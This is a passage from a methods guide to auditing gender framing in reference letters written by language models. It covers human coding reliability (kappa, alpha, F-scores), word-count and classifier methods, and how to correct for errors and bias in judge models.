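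Fuoli divides the work into seven steps: define the scope, choose a software tool, draft a coding manual for the texts at hand, test reliability, revise the manual, code all the texts and analyse the results. Coders repeat the testing and revising until revisions no longer improve agreement. Fuoli recommends two reliability tests. In the first, one person codes the same texts again after a break to test stability. In the second, different people code the same texts independently and compare their results. Each round of testing should use texts that were not used to revise the manual.

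### Units and guidelines

The first decision is how much text gets one label. In *Annotating Expressions of Appraisal in English*, Read, Hope and Carroll (2007) considered four options, using sentences such as "The design was deceptively simple and belied his ingenuity". If the unit is a single word, "deceptively" looks like an accusation of dishonesty. If it is the whole sentence, one label has to cover both the design and the designer. Splitting the sentence at "and" solves this, but a single clause can still contain two evaluations, as in "his remarkable ingenuity". Read and colleagues therefore let coders mark any run of words, but the coders then chose different boundaries. One marked "hideous mess" as a single expression and the other marked "hideous" and "mess" separately, so the researchers counted overlapping expressions as matches.

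Where coders draw the boundaries between evaluations also affects the totals. Fuoli quotes a company that claims "a steadfast commitment to the highest standards of ethics, safety, and corporate citizenship", which could count as one to five evaluations. An auditor can avoid the problem by recording only whether a letter contains a category, but this loses repetition, where Trix and Psenka found some of their clearest differences. The coders' agreement matters on whichever measure the audit will report. Two coders may mark different phrases as hedges and still agree that the letter contains one.

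The manual should settle borderline cases in advance. This table lists problems, most of them adapted from Fuoli to fit reference letters, with a possible rule for each.

| Problem | Example | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Joined adjectives | "hardworking and reliable" | Count once if both fall in the same category. |
| Praise for something that has not happened | "She will become an outstanding scientist" | Code separately from praise for what she has done. |
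| Negation that only reports a fact | "She did not join the second trial" | Code as a denial only if it rejects a view that readers might hold. |
| A word that fits several categories | "diligent" | Always code as effort. |
| Praise for a skill | "Her communication skills are excellent" | Code as ability, with the candidate as the target. |

The last rule follows a decision tree in *Enhanced Evaluative Language Annotation through Refined Theoretical Framework and Workflow* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025). When the target is something people produce, coders label the phrase Judgement if they can trace the target to a person and the evaluation keeps its meaning when applied to that person. The compliment on communication skills meets both conditions, so it counts as Judgement and no longer needs a second code.

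### Coding blind

Coders should not know which group a candidate belongs to or which model wrote the letter. The auditor can replace names and pronouns with "the candidate", remove formatting typical of one model and shuffle the letters. The same person should code both letters of a pair, some time apart, so that a strict coder is equally strict with Adam and Anna. Letters may still contain clues, so the auditor can ask coders at the end to guess each candidate's gender and check whether they do better than chance.

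Ordinary coding errors make a real difference look smaller. Suppose that 24% of letters for women and 12% of letters for men contain a doubt raiser, and that a coder misses a third of those letters and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The coder will report rates of 19.8% and 12.4%, so the gap shrinks from 12 points to 7.4. The auditor would need about 383 letters per arm instead of 157, by the formula for comparing two rates.

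Errors that depend on the candidate's group are worse, because they can create a difference that isn't there. If the true rate is 12% for everyone, but the coder knows the candidates' gender and wrongly flags 10% of the clean letters for women and 5% of those for men, the measured gap will be 4.4 points.

### Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of items that two coders label the same way. It is too generous, because some of that agreement is luck. Two people who chose between two categories by tossing coins would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

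κ = (P(A) − P(E)) ÷ (1 − P(E))

P(A) is the observed agreement and P(E) is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each coder uses each category. If two coders sort 100 compliments into praise for ability and praise for effort, P(A) is the proportion of compliments they put in the same category.

| | Coder 2: ability | Coder 2: effort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coder 1: ability** | 40 | 10 | 50 |
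| **Coder 1: effort** | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| **Total** | 45 | 55 | 100 |

The coders agree on 85 of the 100, so P(A) is 0.85. By chance, both would choose ability 0.50 × 0.45 of the time and effort 0.50 × 0.55 of the time, for a total expected agreement of 0.50. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.70, which means they achieved 70% of the agreement that was possible beyond chance.

Di Eugenio and Glass (2004), in *The Kappa Statistic*, describe a widely used scale from the communication researcher Klaus Krippendorff. Agreement scores of 0.8 or higher support firm conclusions, scores from 0.67 up to 0.8 support tentative ones, and lower scores are disregarded. Krippendorff himself considered these cut-offs only plausible, and Fuoli notes that Appraisal research has no agreed threshold.

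Kappa becomes hard to interpret when a category is rare. Suppose the coders now check 100 letters for doubt raisers.

| | Coder 2: doubt raiser | Coder 2: none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coder 1: doubt raiser** | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| **Coder 1: none** | 4 | 90 | 94 |
| **Total** | 6 | 94 | 100 |

The coders agree on 92% of the letters when coding doubt raisers, but chance alone would produce 88.7% agreement, so kappa is only 0.29. Di Eugenio and Glass give a more extreme example, in which 90% agreement yields a kappa of 0.80 when two categories are equally common and −0.05 when one makes up 95% of the labels. They would like to call the agreement substantial in both cases, and suggest reporting 2 × P(A) − 1 alongside kappa, where P(A) is the observed proportion of agreement. For the doubt raisers, that figure is 0.84.

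Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, draw the opposite conclusion from the same example, that 90% agreement can be worse than chance. Their reading suits an audit of doubt raisers better. Of the ten letters flagged by at least one coder, only two were flagged by both, so the low kappa reflects a real problem with the category. But kappa is also fragile here, since it would have risen from 0.29 to 0.54 if both coders had flagged just two more of the disputed letters. An auditor should publish the full table for any rare category and have both coders read enough letters for the category to appear at least a few dozen times.

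### What Krippendorff's alpha adds

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead of agreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

For the table of compliments, alpha is also 0.70. Its main advantage is that it works with any number of coders, even if some of them skipped letters, and can treat some disagreements as worse than others. For example, if coders rate the force of praise as low, medium or high, a common version of alpha counts a disagreement between low and high four times as heavily as one between low and medium.

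Alpha also calculates chance agreement from all the coders' labels combined, whereas kappa uses how often each coder applies each label. Di Eugenio and Glass show that kappa can therefore be higher when coders differ in the categories they prefer. They compare two tables that both have 65% agreement. Kappa is 0.27 when the coders use the categories about equally often, but 0.42 when one coder strongly prefers a category that the other uses less. A version of kappa that combines the labels, and is almost identical to alpha, gives 0.27 for both tables.

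Neither measure suits finding evaluative expressions, because coders can mark any run of words and so have no fixed list of items to agree on. Researchers normally use an F-score instead. If two coders each mark 100 expressions and 70 of them match, the F-score is 0.70.

### How reliable Appraisal coding has been

In the study by Read and colleagues, two people who knew the framework well coded 38 newspaper book reviews, about 37,000 words in all. One marked 3,176 expressions and the other 2,886, and their agreement on which expressions to mark had an F-score of 0.698. When a match also required the same type of Attitude, the scores were 0.519 for Affect, 0.586 for Judgement and 0.567 for Appreciation. These scores count both missed expressions and different labels as disagreement.

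Agreement was lower still for the finer categories that matter in reference letters: 0.431 for capacity, 0.395 for tenacity and 0.459 for entertain, the category for most hedges. When both coders had marked an expression, they gave it different labels 9% of the time at the broadest level (Attitude, Engagement or Graduation) and 43% of the time at the finest.

In a longer article also called *Annotating expressions of Appraisal in English*, Read and Carroll (2012) use the cases on which the coders agreed as a standard for testing software. This is reasonable, but it leaves out the hardest cases, so software will probably look more accurate on such a standard than on ordinary text.

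Fuoli and Hommerberg (2015), in *Optimising transparency, reliability and replicability*, achieved better agreement on letters to shareholders from BP and four other oil companies. They coded about a quarter of the material independently and reached an average F-score of 0.79 for finding expressions, with Judgement lowest at 0.71. After they discussed their disagreements, the average rose to 0.98. Only the scores from before the discussion measure reliability, because the coders were no longer independent afterwards.

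They also had an easier task than an auditor of framing would, because they left out invoked evaluation and praise for hypothetical achievements, which they could not identify reliably. Agreement is likely to be lower in an audit that includes implied praise and criticism.

Coding was slow even with these restrictions. The agreement test took about 60 hours of work, and coding the whole collection took another 25, or roughly an hour per 1,000 words. At that rate, one person would need about 94 hours to code 314 letters of 300 words each.

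Training can raise agreement considerably. Zeng and colleagues asked two graduate students who had never done such coding to annotate news reports about COVID-19. In the first test, the students marked 810 distinct expressions but had only 341 in common, and kappa for the subcategories was 0.360. After three more rounds with revised guidelines, kappa was 0.794. The paper also calls this 79.4% agreement, but percentage agreement is a different measure and is normally higher than kappa. The same two people coded in every round, so some of the improvement may come from learning each other's habits. A third coder who had only the manual would provide a better test of the manual.

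### Students and language models on TED talks

Imamovic and colleagues had 24 students code 22 TED talks, two students to a talk, during a one-semester course. The students had to decide whether each sentence was evaluative before giving it a type of Attitude. A researcher with experience of Appraisal coded 440 of the sentences as a standard, and three language models then coded sentences. The table gives the average alpha.

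| Coders compared | Evaluative or not | Affect | Judgement | Appreciation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students with each other | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Students and expert | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Qwen and expert | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Llama and expert | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Mistral and expert | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

Every figure is far below 0.67. Students agreed moderately on whether a sentence was evaluative in talks about education or technology, and much less in talks about history or psychology. But different students coded different subjects, so the difference could come from the talks or the students. In the entertainment talks, the students agreed well with each other but poorly with the expert, so agreement between coders doesn't rule out a shared mistake.

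Imamovic and colleagues trace many of the disagreements to three causes, all of which could affect letters:

- **The wrong target.** One student coded "I think it's been a weird 100 years" as Judgement, perhaps because "weird" often describes people, although the speaker was assessing a period of time. In another sentence, a student coded the feelings of an audience when the guidelines asked only for the speaker's. "Well liked by her colleagues" invites the same mistake.
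- **Explicit and implied meanings in one sentence.** In "Despite everything, she stood tall and smiled", an example from the guidelines, the smile expresses a feeling and the whole sentence implies resilience. Students could choose either or both, and did not have to record which they meant.
- **Long sentences.** One speaker said that biologists get furious with him because there is "absolutely no evidence" for life beyond Earth. One student coded only the fury and the other only the second half.

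To address these problems, the researchers suggest having coders mark the words that justify a label, specifying in the guidelines whether implied meanings count, and splitting long sentences into clauses. The students also had no chance to compare their work after coding. Doing so would probably have caught simple slips, such as a student's failure to mark "really badly lost" as evaluative.

For the machine half of the study, Imamovic and colleagues first tried three prompts on Qwen, a fairly small open-weight model. Against the expert's labels, the prompts had F1 scores of 0.43, 0.24 and 0.49. The best one, as printed in the paper, tells the model to rely on "the definitions above" but contains no definitions. The prompt with the fullest definitions came second. This shows that a prompt's score is a poor guide to whether the model is applying the intended categories, though the test had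 too few sentences to show that definitions are unhelpful.

With the best prompt, all three models did well on Affect (F1 of 0.73 to 0.74) but badly on Judgement (0.26 to 0.32). They missed about four in five of the sentences the expert coded as Judgement, often labelling them Affect instead, and this would be a serious failing in an audit of letters.

Fine-tuning Qwen (training it further) on the expert's labels raised its F1 for spotting evaluative sentences from 0.69 to 0.77. The paper's other figures imply that about 58% of the test sentences were evaluative, so labelling every sentence evaluative would have scored about 0.73. Fine-tuning worsened the results for the categories, and F1 for Affect fell from 0.74 to 0.17.

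The paper concludes that the models agreed with the expert more than the students did. The comparison isn't quite fair, because each model's row compares only two coders, while the students' row measures agreement among three people and so also reflects any disagreement between the two students. The standard is also one expert's judgment, so we can't tell how much of the models' apparent error is reasonable disagreement.

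### Disagreement as error or as information

Artstein and Poesio treat agreement as a precondition for trusting the data, because when coders contradict each other, an outsider cannot tell which label is right. On this view, the auditor should clarify the guidelines, retrain the coders and settle each remaining dispute with a single label. The published result should include the agreement measured before any discussion.

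Other researchers doubt that each phrase has one correct label. Martin and White regard a text as open to several readings, and some users of their framework prefer detailed interpretation to consistent counts. Imamovic and colleagues recommend that future studies consider a "perspectivist" approach, which keeps the different labels instead of forcing a choice. In an example from Read and colleagues, a reviewer called Vermeer an artist "neglected and wronged by critics". One coder took this as the artist's dissatisfaction and the other as criticism of the critics. Both readings are sensible, so keeping only one label would lose part of the sentence's meaning.

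Both views are right about different cases, and the stability test helps to tell those cases apart. A coder who labels the same phrase differently a week later has probably made a slip or is unsure of the rule. If two coders disagree and each repeats their original label, they probably read the phrase differently. Coders should rarely differ in this way about explicit wording, such as whether the letter contains "appears", and a coder who overlooks the word has made an error. But experienced members of hiring committees may disagree about whether "appears well liked" makes a reader doubt Anna.

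For implied evaluation, the auditor should use more than two coders, preferably people who read such letters in their work, and publish each person's labels. Artstein warns in a later chapter that one overall coefficient can hide differences between coders and between easy and difficult items. The auditor can also calculate the gap between Anna's letters and Adam's separately for each coder. Disagreements about individual sentences matter little if all five coders find more implied doubt in Anna's letters, but if only two do, the gap depends on who is reading, and an average would hide that.

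## Coding at scale with word lists, classifiers and judge models

An audit for a two-point gap requires 8,860 letters of 300 words each, which would take one person about 2,700 hours to code by hand. Software can label them in an afternoon. Word-list methods count how often listed words appear in a text, trained classifiers learn categories from labelled examples, and judge models are language models prompted to answer a question about a text. All three make mistakes, and the ones that matter most in an audit of framing are those that depend on whom a letter describes or which model wrote it.

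### Word lists

The best-known program for counting words is LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count). According to LIWC's *How It Works*, the program compares each word in a text with more than 100 dictionaries and reports the percentage of words that match each one. The "affiliation" dictionary, for example, has over 350 entries, including "community" and "together". Lists of agentic and communal words work the same way, so a 300-word letter with three words from a list scores 1% on that list.

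Counting words from a list takes little compute, and anyone who repeats the count gets the same result. But the count doesn't take the rest of the sentence into account. An auditor who counts ability words with a list that contains "brilliant" will count the word even where it doesn't describe ability.

| Sentence | Matches | What the count gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "I would not call her brilliant." | 1 | The writer denies the compliment. |
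| "Her brilliant supervisor designed the trial." | 1 | The compliment is for someone else. |
| "She gave a brilliant farewell party." | 1 | The compliment has nothing to do with her work. |
| "She led the trial and published it in two leading journals." | 0 | The facts imply ability without naming it. |

As with human coders, errors that are more common for one group can create a false difference between groups. For example, if a word list counts praise for Anna's supervisor as praise for Anna, and does the same for Adam, a model that praises Anna's supervisor more often would inflate her ability score relative to his.

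Wan and Chang (2024), in *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?*, tested published lists of agentic and communal words on 373 sentences from biographies. The lists classified 46.65% of the sentences correctly, and a sentiment classifier managed 52.28%. But 174 of the sentences, also 46.65%, were communal, so a program that labeled every sentence communal would have done exactly as well as the lists. Probably few sentences contained a listed word and the program treated the rest as communal by default, which also fits the other scores they reported. The test therefore suggests that the lists rarely match anything, but it doesn't show how often a match is wrong.

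An auditor who uses a word list should report how many letters contain at least one match and read a random sample of matches in context. *Who Gets Which Message?* (2026) adds up the matches in all the messages a model wrote for men, does the same for women, and compares the two totals with an odds ratio. A few messages that repeat the same word can dominate such totals, so an auditor who pools counts across letters should also check how much the ratio varies by repeatedly drawing a random set of CVs, with all their letters, and recalculating it.

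### Contrasting every word

Instead of choosing a word list, an auditor can compare how often every word occurs in two sets of letters, but it is hard to decide which differences matter. Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin' Words*, illustrate the problem with US Senate speeches about abortion from 1999 and 2000. When they ranked words by the difference in their share of each party's speech, common words such as "to" and "the" came near the top. When they used odds ratios, obscure words ranked highest. The odds of a Republican using "baby" or a related word were 5.4 times those of a Democrat, which is informative, but the odds ratio for "April" was even higher, at 7.4.

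Chance distorts both rankings, because common words produce large differences in frequency by chance and rare words produce large ratios. Deleting function words doesn't solve the problem, and in this case it would also have deleted "her", which matters in a debate about abortion. Monroe and his co-authors instead add a prior, a set of imaginary observations that reflect how common each word normally is, and then divide the difference by its standard error.

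Let y₁ and y₂ be a word's counts in the two sets, and n₁ and n₂ the total number of words in each set. The prior adds α occurrences of the word and α₀ words in total to each set. The log-odds ratio is

δ = ln[(y₁ + α) ÷ (n₁ + α₀ − y₁ − α)] − ln[(y₂ + α) ÷ (n₂ + α₀ − y₂ − α)].

The variance of δ is approximately 1 ÷ (y₁ + α) + 1 ÷ (y₂ + α), and dividing δ by the square root of this variance gives a z-score.

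Suppose a model has written 50,000 words of letters for men and 50,000 for women, using "brilliant" 40 times for men and 20 times for women. The prior is 5,000 words, with each word as common as it is in the two sets combined, so the prior count α for "brilliant" is 3. The difference in log-odds, δ, is ln(43 ÷ 54,957) − ln(23 ÷ 54,977) ≈ 0.63. Its variance is approximately 1/43 + 1/23 ≈ 0.067, which gives a standard error of about 0.26 and a z-score of 0.63 ÷ 0.26 ≈ 2.4.

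| Word | Letters for men | Letters for women | Difference | Odds ratio without prior | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 2,600 | 2,500 | 100 | 1.04 | 1.4 |
| "brilliant" | 40 | 20 | 20 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| "fearless" | 4 | 0 | 4 | Infinite | 1.3 |

The raw difference puts "the" first and the odds ratio puts "fearless" first. Only the z-score puts "brilliant" first.

The size of the prior affects the result. *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025) applies the method to stories written by models and uses the whole collection as the prior. Doing the same here would raise α for "brilliant" to 60 and lower its z-score to 1.5. The auditor should therefore choose the prior before looking at the words.

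Even a high z-score is only preliminary evidence. The formula treats every occurrence of a word as independent, although a model may use "brilliant" three times in one letter. Among 5,000 different words, about 250 would pass the usual threshold of 1.96 by chance if the approximation held for all of them. The auditor should first remove names and pronouns, then draw up a shortlist and test it on letters from new CVs. The method can also find phrases, such as "appears well liked".

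### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier can recognise a category in sentences that contain none of the words on a list. Wan and colleagues built one for agentic and communal language in their 2023 study of model-written letters, *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*. They had ChatGPT write agentic and communal versions of biographies, then trained BERT, an older and much smaller language model, to tell the versions apart. Its accuracy was about 90% on biographies from the same source, but fell to 66% on the sentences that Wan and Chang later collected.

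Wan and Chang trained a replacement classifier on single sentences. ChatGPT again wrote an agentic and a communal version of each sentence. Two people then checked the labels and could mark a sentence as neutral. The final dataset has 3,724 sentences, and the classifier labelled 91.69% of the test sentences correctly. Because each original sentence has both an agentic and a communal version, the classifier is unlikely to learn to label sentences as agentic just because they are about men.

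That accuracy probably doesn't carry over to real letters, because ChatGPT wrote the training and test sentences to be clearly agentic or clearly communal. One of the examples it was given contrasts an "achievement-oriented individual" who is in charge of people and projects with a "people-oriented individual" who is part of various teams. Real letters also contain neutral sentences such as "I have known her for three years", which the classifier still has to label agentic or communal. The classifier also learned the distinction as ChatGPT draws it, which is a problem when ChatGPT is one of the models under test.

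Results from the same classifier may also be on different scales. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), a study of student essays, subtracts the share of agentic sentences in texts about women from the share in texts about men. Wan and Chang subtract the communal share from the agentic share for each gender before comparing the genders, which doubles the gap because the two shares add up to 100%. In a set of human-written biographies, 68.9% of sentences about men and 63.8% of sentences about women were agentic, a gap of about 5 points by the first method and 10 by the second.

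### Guessing the candidate's gender

Another kind of classifier predicts which group a letter is about after the obvious clues are removed. If it succeeds, the wording must differ between groups in some way, and the auditor can look for the words the classifier relied on.

In *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained three models to guess applicants' gender from 8,992 human-written letters to an American anaesthesiology programme. They first replaced male words with female ones, so that every "he" became "she". The models were right 61% to 63% of the time, which the paper describes as well above chance. But 69% of the letters were for men, so always guessing "male" would have done better. Averaging the accuracy for women and the accuracy for men is more informative, because pure guessing would then score 50%.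 The best model scored 57% on this measure, so the letters did contain clues to gender, but weak ones.

The words associated with women included "humanitarian", "delightful" and "children", and those associated with men included "military", "combat" and "humble". Some of these may simply describe different careers. If more of the men had served in the armed forces, "military" would reflect that rather than how writers treat men.

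The researchers then masked the most predictive words and retrained the models. The macro F1 score of Llama 2, an older open-weight model from Meta, fell from 0.56 to 0.41, but its accuracy rose to 69%. With one set of words masked, all its scores match those of a model that answers "male" for every letter. Llama 2 had stopped distinguishing between letters, so the drop in its F1 score is weak evidence of how much the masked words mattered. The best model lost only one to three points.

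Training a classifier to tell two groups of texts apart works better with matched pairs. If a model writes one letter for Adam and one for Anna from each CV, the two groups are the same size and based on the same careers, so if the classifier can tell whom a letter is for with accuracy reliably above 50%, the model wrote about them differently. With 400 test letters, random guessing would usually score between 45% and 55%. The auditor has to put both letters from a CV in the same set, either training or test.

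Monroe and his co-authors object to using classifiers to find distinctive words because this treats a senator's words as determining party, when party influences the words. The objection is fair if the aim is to describe how two sets of letters differ, which z-scores do more directly. A classifier is more useful for checking whether they differ at all, since it can pick up combinations of words that no single count reveals.

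### Judge models and *Frame In, Frame Out*

A judge model needs no training examples. The auditor describes a category in a prompt and asks whether a text contains it. In *Frame In, Frame Out*, Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) used judge models to build what they describe as the first large-scale benchmark of framing in news summaries by language models. It uses BBC articles, each with a one-sentence human-written summary. One human summary reports that shops in South Africa had sold donkey, water buffalo and goat meat as burgers and sausages. A model's summary of the same article describes the country as "hit by a growing scandal". Pastorino and Moosavi call the model's summary framed because it puts an interpretation ahead of the event.

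Three OpenAI models (GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo) labelled 15,499 summaries as framed or not framed, and each summary received the majority label. The summaries came from 27 systems, most of them older ones such as BART, GPT-2, GPT-3 and early versions of Claude. An expert in linguistics also labelled a random sample of 320 summaries and settled doubtful cases with a colleague. The majority labels agreed moderately with the expert's, with a kappa of 0.616, which is below the 0.67 minimum for even tentative conclusions on Krippendorff's scale.

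Human writers framed about 53% of political stories and 31% of stories on health and science. Larger models, including GPT-4, Claude and LLaMA, often exceeded both figures. Small models often framed less than the human writers, partly because their summaries were too poor to convey any interpretation.

Length may explain some of this. According to the paper, framed texts averaged 147 words and the others 83, which are implausible lengths for one-sentence summaries. Length correlated only weakly with framing (0.19), but a judge model that reacts to length would still find less framing in the outputs of terse models.

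Nearly every reference letter presents its subject through an evaluation, so a judge model would probably label both Adam's and Anna's letters as framed. An auditor would need to ask the model separately whether each letter praises ability, praises effort or hedges a compliment.

### Correcting a judge's errors

Pastorino and Moosavi adjusted the jury's counts for its mistakes. The expert agreed with 77.8% of the jury's "framed" labels, and considered 16.3% of the summaries with the label "not framed" to be framed after all. So each "framed" label counts as 0.778 of a framed summary, and each "not framed" label as 0.163. If the jury labels 40% of one system's summaries and 60% of another's as framed, the corrected rates are

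0.40 × 0.778 + 0.60 × 0.163 ≈ 41%

0.60 × 0.778 + 0.40 × 0.163 ≈ 53%.

A 20-point gap shrinks to 12 points. With these weights, every system scores between 16% and 78%, even if the jury gives all of that system's summaries the same label.

The weights rest on an assumption that is unlikely to hold, which is that a "framed" label is equally trustworthy for every system. If a system rarely frames anything, more of the labels it receives will be false alarms. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that this kind of correction is biased when the true rates differ. They recommend an older formula from medical screening:

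corrected rate = (p + q₀ − 1) ÷ (q₁ + q₀ − 1)

Here p is the rate the judge reports, q₁ is its sensitivity (the share of framed texts it labels as framed) and q₀ is its specificity (the share of other texts it labels as not framed). The weights and the kappa in *Frame In, Frame Out* imply that q₁ and q₀ were both about 0.81. With these values, the formula corrects the reported 40% and 60% to about 34% and 66%, so the gap grows to 32 points instead of shrinking to 12. About 69% of the first system's "framed" labels and 89% of the second's would then be correct, so a single weight of 78% is wrong for both.

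The screening formula assumes that the judge has the same error rates on every system. Suppose two models each use evaluative framing in 40% of their summaries, but the second writes more vividly. The judge catches 81% of the framed summaries from both models, but wrongly flags 19% of the first model's neutral summaries and 30% of the second's.

| | First model | Second model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
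| True rate | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| Rate the judge reports | 44% | 50% | 7 |
| After fixed weights | 43% | 47% | 4 |
| After the screening formula | 40% | 51% | 11 |

The gaps come from the unrounded rates. One correction shrinks the false gap and the other enlarges it, but neither removes it.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case in which the correction made the estimate much worse. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the judge, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points below Qwen. Applying the screening formula with one set of error rates for both models widened that gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

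Fiedler recommends checking the judge separately on each model with Youden's index, J = q₁ + q₀ − 1, which is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. In biology, J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. A shared correction can mislead even when the J values are similar. In mathematics, they were 0.52 and 0.40, a difference that could be due to chance, and the two models were almost equally accurate, but the shared correction put Gemma 9 points behind Qwen.

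### FRANZ and uneven accuracy across labels

A judge can also be reliable for one category and poor for another. Pawar, Masud and colleagues (2026), in *Not What, But How*, present a set of judges called FRANZ, which scores how a model addresses its reader along four dimensions:

- whether it writes as an insider of the user's country or as an outsider;
- whether it sounds like a person, for example by expressing emotion, empathy or approval;
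- whether it generalises about a group of people;
- whether it follows four maxims of good conversation (quality, quantity, relation and manner) from the philosopher Paul Grice.

The researchers collected 376,000 questions from Reddit forums about seven countries and had three fairly small open-weight models answer them, producing about 1.1 million responses. Judges based on Llama 3.1 then assigned about 16 million labels. Ministral wrote as an insider more often than Gemma or Llama and generalised the most in nearly every group of questions. By design, FRANZ does not measure how certain a model sounds about a claim, so it would not detect the hedge in Anna's letter.

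Two people checked 150 responses for each dimension, making 4,500 judgements in all. The table lists some of the judge models' labels and how often each person accepted them.

| Label | First checker | Second checker |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions a personal history | 100% | 100% |
| Outsider | 99% | 96% |
| Insider | 75% | 100% |
| Approves of the user (validation) | 83% | 87% |
| Generalises about a group | 71% | 71% |
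| Keeps to the topic (relation) | 51% | 73% |

The high figures are less impressive than they look. When a feature is very rare, a judge that always answers "absent" will nearly always be right, so an auditor needs to know a judge's accuracy on the cases where the feature is present. The procedure may also have inflated the results, because the checkers judged whether a given label was correct, and people tend to accept a plausible answer they are shown.

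Having 1.1 million responses doesn't compensate for these errors. In a sample that large, even a tiny difference between models will be statistically significant, whether it comes from the models or from the judge. Pawar and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cannot separate the two sources. They also found that responses in an insider's voice were more likely to express empathy, but they point out that both judges may be reacting to the same words, since a phrase such as "I understand how frustrating that is" sounds both personal and empathetic.

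### How the question affects the verdict

A judge model's answer depends partly on how the auditor words the question. In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 14 judges opposite questions about the same texts, such as whether a comment is toxic and whether it is non-toxic. A consistent judge should answer yes to one and no to the other. The tasks covered toxicity, truthfulness, grammar and whether a response gives usable help with a forbidden request.

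All 14 judges sometimes contradicted themselves. GPT-5-mini did so least, for 5.7% of texts on average, and the smallest Llama model did so for 66%. For some mid-sized models, the rate varied widely with what they were judging. Qwen 2.5 14B contradicted itself on 4% of the grammar items but 71% of the toxicity items. Llama judges leaned slightly towards answering yes regardless of the question, and OpenAI's judges towards answering no.

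If an auditor asks the same question about every letter, a constant lean towards yes will affect Adam's and Anna's letters alike. It distorts the comparison more when one set contains more borderline wording, because the phrasing of a question is most likely to decide the answer in borderline cases. The auditor can ask both phrasings of the question, accept the consistent answers and send the contradictory ones to a human coder. Scoring instructions also matter, as they did in Han's Symmetry Decomposition Evaluation.

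Angus and O'Neill (2024), in *Paired Completion*, avoid asking a question altogether. They measure how probable a model finds a text after each of two opposing statements. "Dog owners have lower blood pressure" is more probable after "Owning a dog will improve your life" than after a sentence against owning one. The score is the difference between the two log-probabilities, so a positive score means that the text fits the first statement better:

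Δ = log P(text | first statement) − log P(text | second statement)

For a letter, statements on one side could attribute the candidate's success to talent, and those on the other to hard work. The method needs only five to ten example sentences for each side, and in tests on generated texts it generally did better than asking a model directly. It requires access to a model's probabilities for a given text, which open-weight models provide but many commercial services don't. The scores also reflect the model's associations, so if it links women's success to hard work, a woman's name alone could change the score.

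### Judges that share the framing

Judge models have the same problem. They are trained on similar text to the models they assess, so a judge may not flag a letter that praises Anna's effort and Adam's results. The studies don't test this directly, but they give reasons for concern. All three judges in *Frame In, Frame Out* came from OpenAI, as did several of the systems they assessed. In FRANZ, a Llama model judged Llama's own responses, and Llama came out as the most restrained of the three models. When Gemma was the judge on a test set, it agreed with Llama at a rate of 0.73.

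Agreement between judge models is weak evidence that their ratings are correct if they all miss the same things. This also applies to the high agreement between graders in Anthropic's political test.

An auditor can test for one form of the problem by giving the judge the same letter twice, once with Adam's name and once with Anna's. The labels should not change. If the judge labels a hedge more often in Adam's version, its own bias is distorting the comparison. Removing names and pronouns before judging helps, as it does with human coders. Neither step will expose a judge that misses the same hedge in everyone's letters. Detecting that requires comparing the judge's labels with careful human coding.

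### A validation routine

The auditor should finalise the judge's prompt on a separate set of letters, then draw a random sample from every combination of candidate group and model. At least two experts should code these letters blind, and without seeing the judge's labels. If they coded only the letters the judge flagged, they would not find what it missed. The auditor should test the judge on each category separately, because the models in the TED-talk study did much better on feelings than on assessments of people.

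The auditor calculates sensitivity and specificity separately for letters about men and women, and for each model. If they differ, the auditor needs separate corrections. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out a simple alternative, which is to subtract the judge's average error on the hand-coded letters from its overall result. Suppose the judge has labelled 5,000 letters for each gender, and experts have coded 300 of each for doubt raisers. For each gender, the auditor would subtract the judge's average error on the 300 letters from its result for the 5,000.

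| | Letters for women | Letters for men |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's rate in all 5,000 letters | 20% | 15% |
| Judge's rate in the 300 hand-coded letters | 21% | 16% |
| Experts' rate in the same 300 letters | 24% | 12% |
| Judge's average error | −3 points | +4 points |
| Corrected rate | 23% | 11% |

The gap grows from 5 points to 12. If the judge and the experts disagree on about 12% of the women's letters and 10% of the men's, the margin of error for this gap is about 5.5 points, assuming the letters are independent. The experts' 600 labels alone would give a margin of about 6.1 points, so the judge's 10,000 labels narrow it very little. If the judge disagreed with the experts on only 3% of letters, and was wrong equally often in both directions, the margin would be about 3 points.

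It is therefore worth checking whether a judge saves any work. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on a dataset of people's preferences between chatbot answers. With the screening formula, none would have given a more precise estimate than the human labels alone. They calculated that a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least 0.85 on both to be worthwhile when half the texts have the feature. When only 12% do, as with doubt raisers in Trix and Psenka's letters for men, it needs about 0.92.

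The auditor repeats the whole comparison with a judge model from another developer, preferably one that did not write any of the letters. The auditor needs to measure the second judge's error rates separately, because a prompt that works for one model may not work for another. If both judges show the same corrected gap, the gap is less likely to come from one judge's bias. If the judges show gaps in opposite directions, the auditor should have people code more letters before claiming a difference, and publish both results.

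## Measuring hedges and omissions

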